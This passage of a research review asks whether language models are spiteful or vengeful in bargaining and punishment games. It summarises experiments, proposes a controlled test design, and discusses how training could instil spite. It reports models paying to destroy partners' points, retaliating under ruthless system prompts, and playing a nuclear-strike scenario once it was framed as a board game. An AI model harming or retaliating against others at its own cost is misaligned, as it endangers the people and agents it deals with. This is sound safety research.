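Accepting a low offer is stronger evidence about spite, but only where the harm would be open. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o would accept $1 out of $100. Under the simple spite model, this implies a σ of about 0.01 or less, far below the 0.2 needed to pay 1 point to destroy 5. That rules out a constant taste for harm large enough to matter, but not one that appears only when the harm is hard to trace, and concealment makes a large difference for people.

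In punishment games, the target has usually done something wrong. Li and Shirado offered models the same 1-to-5 price that Abbink and Herrmann used, but only after a partner had failed to give or someone had taken a stranger's points. Their second-party game would be much more useful here with a small change to the prompt, stating that the partner had given 50 points. Both players would then have the same number of points, so a model that still paid to remove 30 would be neither retaliating nor reducing inequality.

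Liu and colleagues came closer, because their observers could also destroy the earnings of someone who had divided the points equally. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini almost never did so, which is evidence against simple spite in either model, though their prompt had told them that an equal split may be fair.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests preferences more broadly, using fifteen tests with 220 menus. These include 39 two-option choices about how many tokens the model and a passive recipient receive. Such choices can show whether a model gives up tokens to lower someone else's payoff, if the menus include that option. They can't show the effect of fear, because a passive recipient can't act against the model.

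### What a direct test would look like

Suppose a model and a partner each have 100 points, and the model can give up 10 of its own to destroy 50 of the partner's. They play once and never meet again. The game is one-sided if only the model can destroy points, and open if the partner will see what happened. In a one-sided, open game, a purely self-interested or inequity-averse model does nothing. An experimenter can then change one feature at a time.

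- **Who can destroy.** In the two-sided version, the partner faces the same choice at the same moment. Any extra destruction comes from fear or from revenge in advance.
- **Who can tell.** In the hidden version, a random draw also removes points, and the partner sees only the total loss. The draw should add to the model's damage, as in Abbink and Sadrieh's game, so that the model can't excuse itself by thinking the points were already lost.
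- **Who has more.** Besides the equal version, the model could have 100 points against 180, or 180 against 100. Only simple spite would lead it to destroy in all three.
- **What it costs.** Removing 50 points could cost 0, 10, 25 or 50. These prices correspond to a σ of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the price at which a model stops gives a rough measure of how much it values the harm.

The combinations make 48 versions of the game, or 4,800 replies per model at 100 replies each. If a model's true rate of destruction were 4 percent, the chance of seeing no destruction in 100 replies would be less than 2 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, that chance would be more than a third, so the one-sided versions with equal endowments should get more replies than the rest.

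The test also needs controls that matter less with people. A model may choose "destroy" because it is the only action available, so some versions should include a harmless action that costs the same. Tagliabue and colleagues made a similar comparison by offering a harmful and a harmless deletion. Another version could let the model add 50 points to the partner's total, since some people seem to want to influence others' outcomes in either direction. The order of the options should vary, and so should the verb, because a model may react to a word such as "destroy" rather than to the payoffs.

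Before interpreting a choice, the experimenter should check that the model can work out each player's final payoff. *LLM economicus?* included such a competence test. The experimenter should also count refusals to play separately, because a model that declines to take part hasn't chosen to spare its partner. Several of the models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers described it as a move in a board game.

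The hidden version hides the choice from the partner but not from the experimenter, and being seen by the experimenter can also affect people. In an experiment in rural Namibia that Jeon and Mago describe, 15.8 percent of participants destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, compared with 29.8 percent when they were anonymous only to one another. The rate under full anonymity was 19.4 percent, so destruction doesn't simply become more common as anonymity increases.

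A base model and its post-trained version can be compared by having both continue a story about two players that breaks off just before one of them decides. If the character destroyed money about as often as people do in the base model's continuations, but rarely in the post-trained model's, post-training would have lowered the rate. A higher rate after post-training would be more worrying. The story measures how a model predicts a character will act, so the post-trained model should also play the game directly.

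The main patterns would mean different things:

| Where the model destroys | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the partner can also destroy | Fear, or revenge in advance |
| Only when the model has less | Inequity aversion |
| One-sided with equal points, less often as the price rises | Spite |
| The same, but only in the hidden version | Spite held back by concern about how it looks |
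| About equally often at every price, even 50 points | The model isn't responding to the payoffs |
| Only when there is no harmless action to choose | A tendency to pick any action on offer |
| Never | No sign of spite toward a stranger who has done nothing |

The last result would be reassuring but narrow, because a vengeful model has nothing to avenge when its partner is a stranger with 100 points. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite to include vengefulness and other desires to frustrate people only under some conditions. To test for vengefulness, the experimenter could run the one-sided game again after telling the model that this partner destroyed its points in an earlier game. The model would have to give up 50 of its own points to destroy 50 of the partner's. If the two start with equal points, inequity aversion wouldn't explain that choice, and neither would self-protection,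 since the partner can't attack again.

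## Whether choices in games measure a stable disposition

If a model destroyed an equal partner's points in a one-sided game, the experimenter would know only what it chose under one prompt. Taylor would call that a preference only if the model acted the same way in many other contexts. She wants to predict how AI systems would behave in a serious conflict with one another, and nobody can yet simulate such a conflict well enough to check the prediction directly.

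Her measurement agenda therefore suggests checks that researchers can run on existing models. Different methods of measuring spite, for example, should give correlated results. A small change to a method, such as new wording, shouldn't change its results much. If two methods disagree, researchers should find out which better predicts the model's behavior in new contexts. They should also look for cases where a method would give false positives or false negatives.

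All these checks assume that the player gives something up when it pays. A person who pays with real money does, but it is unclear whether a model does.

### What a model loses by paying

A model that spends 6 points to punish someone loses nothing it could have used later. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to offer models something real. Because OpenAI charges for its models by the token, the researchers told four OpenAI models in December 2022 that they would buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens "to use your services", with the number depending on the model's answer.

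The researchers first tested whether the models would take tokens when nobody else was involved. One prompt required the model to write the number of tokens it accepted, while the other gave it all the tokens unless it wrote a number to refuse. A self-interested model writes the maximum in the first case and zero in the second, so a model that copies the largest number in the prompt fails the second test. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took all the tokens in 92 percent of its decisions, compared with 16 to 19 percent for the other three. Among those three, text-babbage-001 took the maximum in 37 percent of trials with the first prompt and 0.5 percent with the second, which strongly suggests copying.

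The models then played a dictator game with the tokens. Text-davinci-003 shared a median of 32 to 36 percent with other OpenAI models, depending on the model, but 22 percent with the experimenter and 24 percent with a charity. The other three models typically shared 1 percent or less. The prompt asked for a number "between 1 and" the total, and text-ada-001 wrote 1 in 95 percent of its choices, so it may have been copying too.

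The first test is a useful control because it checks whether a model takes free tokens for itself. If the model doesn't, it isn't making a sacrifice when it gives tokens away. Most later experiments with games don't check for this.

The tokens are less convincing as a real stake. Buying them pays OpenAI and lets someone run the model again, but it does not affect the instance that made the choice. The model's input is also the same whether or not the experimenters keep their promise, so it cannot respond differently to real and imaginary tokens.

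People usually know whether the money is real, and this affects their choices somewhat. In *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, Masclet and Rebière (2023) ran two giving games, in addition to the money-burning game discussed earlier, with both real and hypothetical money. According to *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, the participants were adult professionals in continuing education, and the amounts differed significantly between real and hypothetical money in most of their decisions. But they responded to prices and endowments in much the same direction with both, and Masclet and Rebière describe hypothetical incentives as a "diluted version" of real ones.

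If this also applied to models, the change in a model's choices between two versions of a game would be more reliable than its rate of destruction in either version. But it may not apply, because people can imagine paying to burn money from having spent and lost it before, while a model has only read about doing so.

Hypothetical money also makes people's answers more alike. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment with 1,195 people in which unpaid answers were less spread out than paid ones and clustered around the equal split. A second experiment with 308 people and larger payments had the same result. GPT-4o gave away half every time, while human results varied more. Part of this difference may therefore come from the stakes, so unpaid people would be a fairer comparison for a model than paid ones.

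### Stated preferences and play

Taylor's first check is whether different measures agree. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, compares models' menu choices with their play in games. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B the fifteen menu tests described earlier. The models also played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose rule they knew. The first was a two-player public goods game. The second was a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. The third was a common-pool dilemma, in which both draw on a shared stock that can run out.

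Each game also had an environmental outcome, which the researchers reported separately from the money. They described the models' preferences in the tests and the games with the same formula:

U = m[(1 − a)x + ay] − q|x − y| + vE

Here x is the model's money, y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and v measure how much money, the gap between the players and the environment influence the model's choices. The altruism weight, a, is the share of m that applies to the partner's money. The researchers estimated these weights together with several kinds of imperfect play, such as random lapses and looking only one round ahead, so that a mistake wouldn't automatically count as a preference.

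In the tests, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5, which means they valued the partner's money as much as their own. A model with that weight would give up one token so that its partner could gain two. In every game, the weight was close to zero, and a model with a weight of zero wouldn't give up a token for any gain to the partner. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests.

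In the last round of all three games, when there is nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the researchers had predicted from the test results, so poor planning doesn't explain the difference. The models may have given less weight to the earnings of a partner known to be following a fixed rule.

The result is weak evidence about spite because the altruism weight can't go below zero. A model that mildly disliked its partner's gains could get the same weight as one that was indifferent to them. A negative q would reward a gap between the players even when the model was behind, and a spiteful player wouldn't enjoy being behind.

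Another test is whether a model works harder for outcomes it has said it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94 percent of its other choices on average, so the choices were consistent.

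The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one offering an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which work was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

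| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is not significantly different from 50 percent. The other three show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

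Choosing to punish in a game is similar to choosing from Zhou and Ackerman's pairs, because in both cases the model picks an outcome from a short list. Even very consistent choices may not affect what the model does when it isn't asked to choose. An earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman describe, had more mixed results. Models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks.

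The harmful outcomes are the most relevant to spite, because a model with a general preference for harm should have worked harder for them. These models did worse work instead. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably discouraged the models from supporting, and they removed outright refusals before judging the work. The weaker work may have been a milder form of refusal.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found closer agreement between stated preferences and behavior. They asked Anthropic models what they would like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms containing letters on their favorite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The models' stated preferences correlated with where they went, though more clearly for some models and conditions than for others. Choosing a letter on a favorite topic is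 close to naming the topic, so this is an easier test than predicting from a menu how a model will behave in a game.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that agreement between independent measures is strong evidence that they measure the same thing, while disagreement could just mean that one of the measures doesn't work. Given the October 2026 result, either the tests or the games could be a poor measure of what the models value.

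### Predicting one game from another

The October 2026 researchers used each model's play in one game to predict its play in the others. They applied the weights and the estimates of imperfect play from the first game without adjustment, then compared the predictions with those of an ideal player that perfectly followed the priorities in the model's persona prompt. In most cases, the model's earlier play predicted its next choice at least as well as the ideal player did. Play in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other games.

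The weights for money and the environment also agreed more closely between games than between the games and the fifteen tests. By Taylor's standard, this favors the games, because a model's play in one game predicts its play in another better than its choices from a menu do.

But these comparisons used persona prompts, and each persona's instructions were the same in every game, so some of the agreement shows only that an instruction has similar effects in different games. Those effects still varied. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, following it exactly would have meant a weight of 1 on the environment. The estimated weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

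The trials without personas are better evidence of a stable default, because the altruism weight was close to zero in all three games. But the researchers described each game in only one way, so they couldn't check whether different wording would change this result.

### Small changes to a dictator game

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma varied many features of a dictator game at once. Ten models from 2024 each played 10,000 trials. In every trial, Ma randomly chose the persona's age, income, job and personality type, the amount of money, and whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the model would meet afterward. In some trials the model could only give money, and in others it could also take some from the recipient.

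Ma found no clear pattern in how the personas affected giving. Personas with higher household incomes gave more in four models and less in Qwen2.5 72B. Earlier research shows which way people respond to 12 of the persona features. Llama 3.1 405B matched people on ten of them and GPT-4o on only two. Larger models didn't consistently behave more like people than smaller ones in the same family.

The relationship between the players had a more consistent effect. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet later, as people do. The other two were the only models with fewer than 800 usable replies, so an effect would have been harder to detect in them. Ma's conclusion that the models' behavior follows no clear pattern therefore fits the persona results better than these results.

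For some models, most replies were unusable because the arithmetic was wrong. Ma asked each model to state how much each player would end up with. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in 96 percent of trials, Qwen2.5 72B in 54 percent and Qwen2.5 7B in 5 percent. Under Taylor's definition, a preference involves choosing actions that the system believes will bring about some consequence. When a model is wrong about who gets what, its choice is weak evidence that it preferred the actual result.

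Small changes, including asking about emotions and renaming the same fine, have also had large effects in other games. But people's choices depend on the method too. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy more money when they have to state in advance what they would do in each situation, and more in field experiments than in laboratories. Across types of game, the rate of destruction ranged from 14 percent in social dilemmas where punished players could strike back to 60 percent in vendetta games, where players take turns stealing from each other.

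A disposition can be stable even if choices vary with the setting. A person who burns money only when nobody can trace it has a fairly stable disposition to do so in secret. A model could have a similar disposition, but its choices would have to change with features that matter to the motive, such as who can see the damage, and stay about the same when an experimenter reorders the options.

### A hundred replies from one model

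Running the same prompt many times doesn't show whether a model's choices depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o, for example, named a minimum acceptable offer of $1 in all 100 trials, but this shows only that it was consistent in one format.

Suppose a model's punishment rate averages 50 percent across all reasonable wordings of a game, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. An experimenter's typical error in estimating that average is roughly the square root of:

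(variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings) + (variance between replies ÷ number of replies)

With one wording, the first term is 20² = 400, so the typical error is at least 20 points whether the experimenter collects 100 replies or 10,000. If the experimenter instead collects five replies to each of 20 wordings, the total is still 100 replies, but the first term falls to 400/20 = 20. The variance between replies to the same wording averages about 2,100, so the second term is about 2,100/100 = 21, and the typical error is about 6 points.

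Repeated replies from one model also can't replace a sample of people. If 35 percent of people punish, they may be a distinct group who would punish again tomorrow, or everyone may punish about a third of the time. An experimenter can tell which by testing the same people twice. A model that punishes in 35 percent of trials is one system whose answers vary, because clearing its context between trials doesn't create a new individual.

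This makes it harder to connect choices in different games. Brañas-Garza and colleagues could identify people who both refused unequal offers and gave nothing as dictators. A model's seventeenth reply in one game has no connection to its seventeenth in another. Researchers can compare several models, or give one model the same set of personas in both games, but this measures differences between models or personas. They could also have a model play both games in one conversation, but its first choice might influence its second.

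The spread of answers also differs between models and people. Most of Ma's models usually gave either nothing or half. In Ma's human comparison data, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half, 5 percent gave everything, and more than 40 percent gave some other amount. Assigning random personas to the models didn't reproduce that variety.

### What a written reason can show

Ma tested whether models' explanations reveal their motives by asking each model to explain its decision and counting words that psychologists associate with compassion and empathy. If they do, these words would be expected to appear more often with larger gifts. Words about positive emotions did so in eight models, and words about belonging, such as "our" and "friends", in nine. Most other categories showed no consistent relationship with gift size, and several were associated with smaller gifts in many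 models.

Counting words is a crude way to analyze an explanation, since "I don't feel sorry for them" contains a word for sadness. But other experiments have also found mismatches between reasons and choices. When Ferraz and colleagues gave responders darker personalities, the responders' explanations became more selfish, but their decisions to accept or reject an offer showed no such trend.

A model's stated reason can affect its choice only if the model writes it before choosing. Even then, the reason may leave out other influences, such as the order of the options.

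Experimenters could test whether a model's stated reason led to its choice by editing the reason. Suppose a model writes that the divider acted unfairly and then punishes. The experimenter could replace that sentence with one about keeping the points and let the model continue. If it still punished, the original sentence probably wasn't what led to the choice. The experimenter could also leave the reason alone and swap the order of the options. If that changed the choice, the reason was at best an incomplete explanation of it.

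### When deployment supplies the same prompt

A tendency that appears only under certain prompts can still cause harm if people use those prompts. Taylor's agenda covers "propensities", or tendencies toward one behavior over another, as well as preferences. A propensity to punish excessively could make a conflict worse even if the model had no lasting wish to harm anyone. Taylor also suggests studying system prompts that tell a model to behave "rationally" or "strategically", which a company might easily write for a bargaining agent.

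Models can follow such instructions very closely. When the October 2026 researchers told models to care only about widening the gap between the players, the models' estimated weight on inequality in the games averaged −0.99, on a scale where −1 means caring only about increasing inequality. A company that told its agent to stay as far ahead of competitors as possible might get similar behavior.

A rare prompt can account for much of the harm. Suppose a model takes excessive revenge in 90 percent of conversations with a ruthless system prompt and in 0.1 percent of all others. If one conversation in a thousand has the ruthless prompt, a million conversations would produce about 900 cases of revenge with that prompt and 999 without it. An average over ordinary prompts would leave out those 900 cases, which are nearly half the total.

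A model's responses are too uniform to represent a population well, and this uniformity matters more in deployment. If a company hires a hundred negotiators, some will let an insult pass, but a hundred copies of one model with the same system prompt may all retaliate.

This argument supports testing models with prompts like the ones they will receive in use. It supports using the existing games less, because they usually state the payoffs in points and list the possible moves. An agent handling a contract dispute reads emails and has to work out for itself that it could harm the other side. Its behavior in a points game may not predict its behavior in the dispute, even with the same system prompt.

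A company's options for stopping a model from retaliating still depend on whether the tendency is a preference. Removing an instruction should stop revenge that depends on it, but a model with a preference in Taylor's sense would keep looking for ways to retaliate under the new prompt. An experimenter can check by giving the model the same dispute with and without the instruction, in several wordings, and comparing how often it retaliates.

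## What comes from human text and what from later training

If a model retaliates without being told to, the tendency must come from its training. The model may have picked it up from human writing, which is full of rejection, revenge and spite. A base model that learns to predict this writing also learns to imitate this behavior. Post-training may leave some of it in place, so that the finished assistant still punishes wrongdoers or turns down unfair offers.

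According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a general wish to impose large costs on others is rare in people, but a wish to punish wrongdoing is ubiquitous, and some belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment. A model that absorbed these patterns from human text should be more vengeful than generally spiteful. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini fit this prediction, because as observers they punished most unequal splits and almost never punished equal ones. But post-training that taught them to value fairness could have had the same effect. A more direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text depicts spiteful people, an intervention Taylor suggests studying.

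The second step predicts that base models reject and retaliate in situations where people do. The third predicts that the post-trained versions still do so, though perhaps less often. Testing either prediction properly requires both versions of the same model. Nearly all the experiments described so far used only post-trained models. Those models were willing to punish, but the tendency could have come from post-training rather than from the base model.

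Human text can also affect a model's choice in more than one way. The model might repeat the result of a published experiment. It might imitate what people do in similar situations, whether or not anyone has studied them. Or it might adopt a character, such as a proud or vengeful person, and reject an offer because that character would.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A recited result should stay the same when an experimenter changes the payoffs, and disappear when the game is no longer recognizable. Imitation should carry over to unfamiliar situations. A character should affect many kinds of behavior, including some that have nothing to do with money.

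### Reciting a famous result

Araujo and Uhlig call recitation "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' written reasons that it plays little or no role in their results. Some of their data support this conclusion. For example, the larger Llama model offered another AI 92 percent of the money, and no well-known experiment would lead a model to do that.

The written reasons are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat a result without citing its source. Many contain terms from game theory, sometimes used wrongly. Some describe the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although both players lose if the responder refuses. Others apply "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, to a game with one round. If the models learned this vocabulary from the research literature, they may have learned typical offers from it too.

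Changing the payoffs is a better test. Bin Tareaf gave twelve open models two versions of an ultimatum game with 100 points. A responder who rejected an offer got nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered one, so a self-interested responder would reject any offer below 40 in the altered version. People are usually said to refuse offers below about a third of the total. A model that had memorized this figure would accept an offer of 37 points in the altered version, whereas a self-interested one would reject it. Each model responded 20 times to each of nine offers between 10 and 50 points.

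Only R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, clearly followed the payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models raised the highest offer they would reject, one from 25 to 33 and the other from 33 to 40, while two lowered it and three didn't change it. Another three had no clear threshold in the altered version, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted 10 points every time when rejecting would have given it 40.

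The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorized boundary. But it would be odd for a memorized threshold to appear only in the version that differs from the published experiments.

A dislike of being ahead could also explain Qwen3-32B's choices. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with β = 0.2 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula values rejecting at 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 points. If α is close to zero, this responder rejects 30 and accepts 33, but accepts every offer in the ordinary game. The altered game can therefore distinguish a memorized threshold from self-interest, but not from every kind of concern for the other player.

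Bin Tareaf found a clearer sign of recitation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. People often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer respond. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 percent of last rounds. Three of ten models showed a last-round effect like this. A spiteful player who feared retaliation might also wait until the last round to defect, but a remembered rule about last rounds seems a more likely explanation.

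Asking a model whether it knows the game isn't a good check for recitation. Bin Tareaf asked models this outside the games, and their answers didn't predict how they played.

Reciting published results probably affects some models' choices more than Araujo and Uhlig allow. Cook and colleagues' dictator game supports this, since models gave less when the game was disguised as a currency trade. But models that set no threshold, or set one far from the human figure, aren't copying the standard result.

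### Comparing base models with assistants

The best evidence that base models learn to imitate people in bargaining comes from conversations that were not in any textbook. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, a person and a language model took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. The researchers hadn't told the people that they were playing against language models.

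For each human decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the conversation so far, then measured the probability it assigned to "accept" and "reject". In 75 of 79 usable pairs, the base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices than those of its counterpart with later training. Across bargaining and three other kinds of repeated game, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

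Differences in prompt format didn't explain the base models' advantage. They still won about five times as often as the post-trained models when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference either.

The post-trained models did better than the base models in 61 of 93 comparisons for the first round of bargaining, but the base models did better in 82 of 86 from the second round on. The post-trained models also did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games in which each player has two options. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training favors behavior people approve of, which is a good guide to simple, familiar games but a poorer one once players begin to retaliate and adjust to each other.

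These results support the second step of the inheritance argument. The base models couldn't have memorized the conversations, so they must have learned something more general about when people refuse. The evidence is weaker for the standard ultimatum game, because that game has only one round.

The results don't show whether base models reject offers more often than post-trained ones, because a correlation doesn't measure the overall rejection rate. If post-training halved a model's probability of rejecting each offer, its correlation with human choices would stay the same.

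Shapira and colleagues also give a formula that shows how a behavior could survive post-training. Training on human feedback usually rewards answers that people prefer, but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best result under those rules is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / c)

Here c determines how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose the base model would reject an offer 30 percent of the time, accepting earns 1 more unit of reward than rejecting, based on people's ratings, and c is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, so the rejection rate falls to about 5 percent. If a different prompt would make the base model reject 90 percent of the time, the same training would lower the rate to about 55 percent. An assistant could therefore rarely reject by default but often reject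 under some prompts. Real training only approximates this formula, and people might rate the same answer differently after a different prompt.

Post-training can also make refusal more common. In Chan and colleagues' stories, only the GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions recommended refusing more often as they got larger.

Comparing more than two versions of a model would help show where such changes come from. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 models from seven families, each with a base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version with further training, such as training on preferences. The paper's games measure cooperation, but having the same models play an ultimatum or punishment game would show at which stage a tendency to reject or punish appears.

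### Does human feedback make models too generous?

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that human feedback made some models too polite. They compare the effect to the "alignment tax", the loss of some abilities when developers train a model to be a helpful assistant. If they are right, base models should make smaller offers than their post-trained versions, but they couldn't check this because they tested only post-trained models.

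Yadav and colleagues also say human feedback caused GPT-4o's bargaining to differ from human benchmarks. They had another model rewrite the prompts for greedy proposers, and GPT-4o's distance from the benchmarks hardly changed. This suggests the differences don't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't show that human feedback caused them, because a tendency learned from the original training text could be just as stable.

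In one direct comparison, however, post-training restrained a cooperative tendency that the base model already had. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma using the logit lens, a technique that estimates from a model's activations at each layer what the model would answer if processing stopped there. In the base model, the tendency to cooperate passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 near the end and stayed high. The instruction-trained version moved back toward defection in its final layer.

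Shapira and colleagues also found that, in one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

The kind of post-training may matter more than whether a model has had any. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people, while the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. All three are post-trained OpenAI models, so post-training doesn't always produce generosity. GPT-5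 mini's low ultimatum offers support the same conclusion.

The evidence doesn't rule out Araujo and Uhlig's suggestion for the models that gave away more than half. The obvious next step would be to run their proposer test on the base versions of Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama model.

### Training a model to be selfish

Lu and colleagues also trained two new versions of GPT-4o, one to be selfish and the other to be moral. Each version learned from 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. The examples for the selfish version chose whatever earned the player the most, given how often people usually cooperate. The examples for the moral version used this formula:

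U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy)

The researchers set κ to 0.5. The second term represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that you would want everyone to follow.

They then tested both versions in an ultimatum game that neither had trained on. The proposer could offer 50 of the 100 points or a smaller share, and both players got 10 points if the responder refused. The table shows how often responders accepted each smaller offer. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

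| Responder's share | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Both new versions rejected the lowest offers far more often than the original model or people did, although neither version's training formula gives a reason to reject them. A player who accepts 15 points gets more than the 10 points each player gets after a refusal, and Lu and colleagues note that a player with the moral utility would accept any offer.

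The training examples may have taught the selfish version to answer zero rather than to maximize its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover always earns more by defecting, so every example gave zero, the code for defecting, as the second mover's answer. If zero also meant "reject" in the ultimatum game, the model might have rejected offers by repeating that answer. But that wouldn't explain why it accepted every offer of 35 or 40 points.

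The selfish version wasn't consistently selfish in other ways either. It always offered an equal split, and in a trust game it returned money to the investor 55 percent of the time, though it would have earned more by keeping everything. So a developer who trains a model to maximize profit in one kind of deal can't assume that it will do so in another, or that it won't reject a deal at its own expense.

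### Looking for generosity inside a model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of generosity inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of 46.4 percent with no persona, 49.1 percent when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1 percent when the prompt called it "selfish". Its default behavior was therefore close to its behavior under the generous persona.

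The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what differed inside the model. This separate network breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. They compared the activations under "generous" and "selfish" prompts, repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts, and kept the 2,048 features most strongly and consistently linked to the difference.

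They then tested whether these features affect the model's choices. While the model read the "generous" prompt, they replaced some of its feature values with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing 328 features that were most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 features that were more active in simpler judgments, such as whether a text is positive or negative, lowered it by 1.0 point.

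Features linked to words such as "equal", "split" and "zero" strongly affected the gifts, while those linked to emotional words had little effect. Most of the emotional words were negative, though, such as "hate" and "sad". Representations of fairness and self-interest seem to matter more for this model than representations of feelings.

The vector that the researchers built from these features also shifted rejection in the ultimatum game. It hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making numbers larger or smaller. This fits the idea of a character better than the idea of recitation, because a model that had memorized a separate result for each game wouldn't need a shared representation of generosity.

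The study can't show whether generosity came from human text, because all the choices came from a post-trained model. Applying Zhang and colleagues' method to the base model could help answer that. If changing the same features had the same effect in the base model, post-training probably didn't create those features.

### Four routes to spite

Human text is only one possible source of spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways training could produce it.

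If people often retaliate when it does them no good, a model that learns from their behavior or ratings may learn to value retaliation, as the inheritance argument describes. Developers could reduce this risk by filtering spiteful examples out of the training data.

Spite can act as a commitment device by making a responder's threat to refuse low offers believable. A responder with simple spite and σ = 2/3 would refuse any offer below $4 out of $10. If proposers know this, they will offer $4 instead of $1, and training that rewards earnings will favor the spiteful responder. This works only if proposers can find out what kind of responder they face.

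Suppose training keeps whichever of two agents has more points. An agent that gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of its rival's then increases its lead by 4. Rewarding the lead, x − y, where x is the agent's points and y is the rival's, is the same as rewarding simple spite with σ = 1. Judging agents by their own points alone would remove this pressure toward spite.

A model might learn to punish for a good reason and then, through faulty generalization, punish far too much. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because anyone who defects once will face punishment forever. If nobody defects during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The model might then carry out the punishment after deployment, when another agent defects by mistake.

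The commitment and reward routes to spite require agents to interact during training, so they mostly wouldn't apply to a model trained only on text and human ratings. Training models to compete or negotiate with one another could make them spiteful even if the original text contained no spite. An assistant could therefore be harmful even if its base model showed no spite.

The selfish version of GPT-4o was trained to pursue its own payoff, but the training made it reject low offers, which reduced that payoff. This is a mild example of faulty generalization. The rejections don't show that the model valued the proposer's loss, and it had no chance to destroy the points of a partner who had as many as it did.

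### When one trait brings others with it

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted from measuring dangerous traits to studying how they arise and how developers can influence them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers reasons for causing suffering outside conflict, and gives more attention to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

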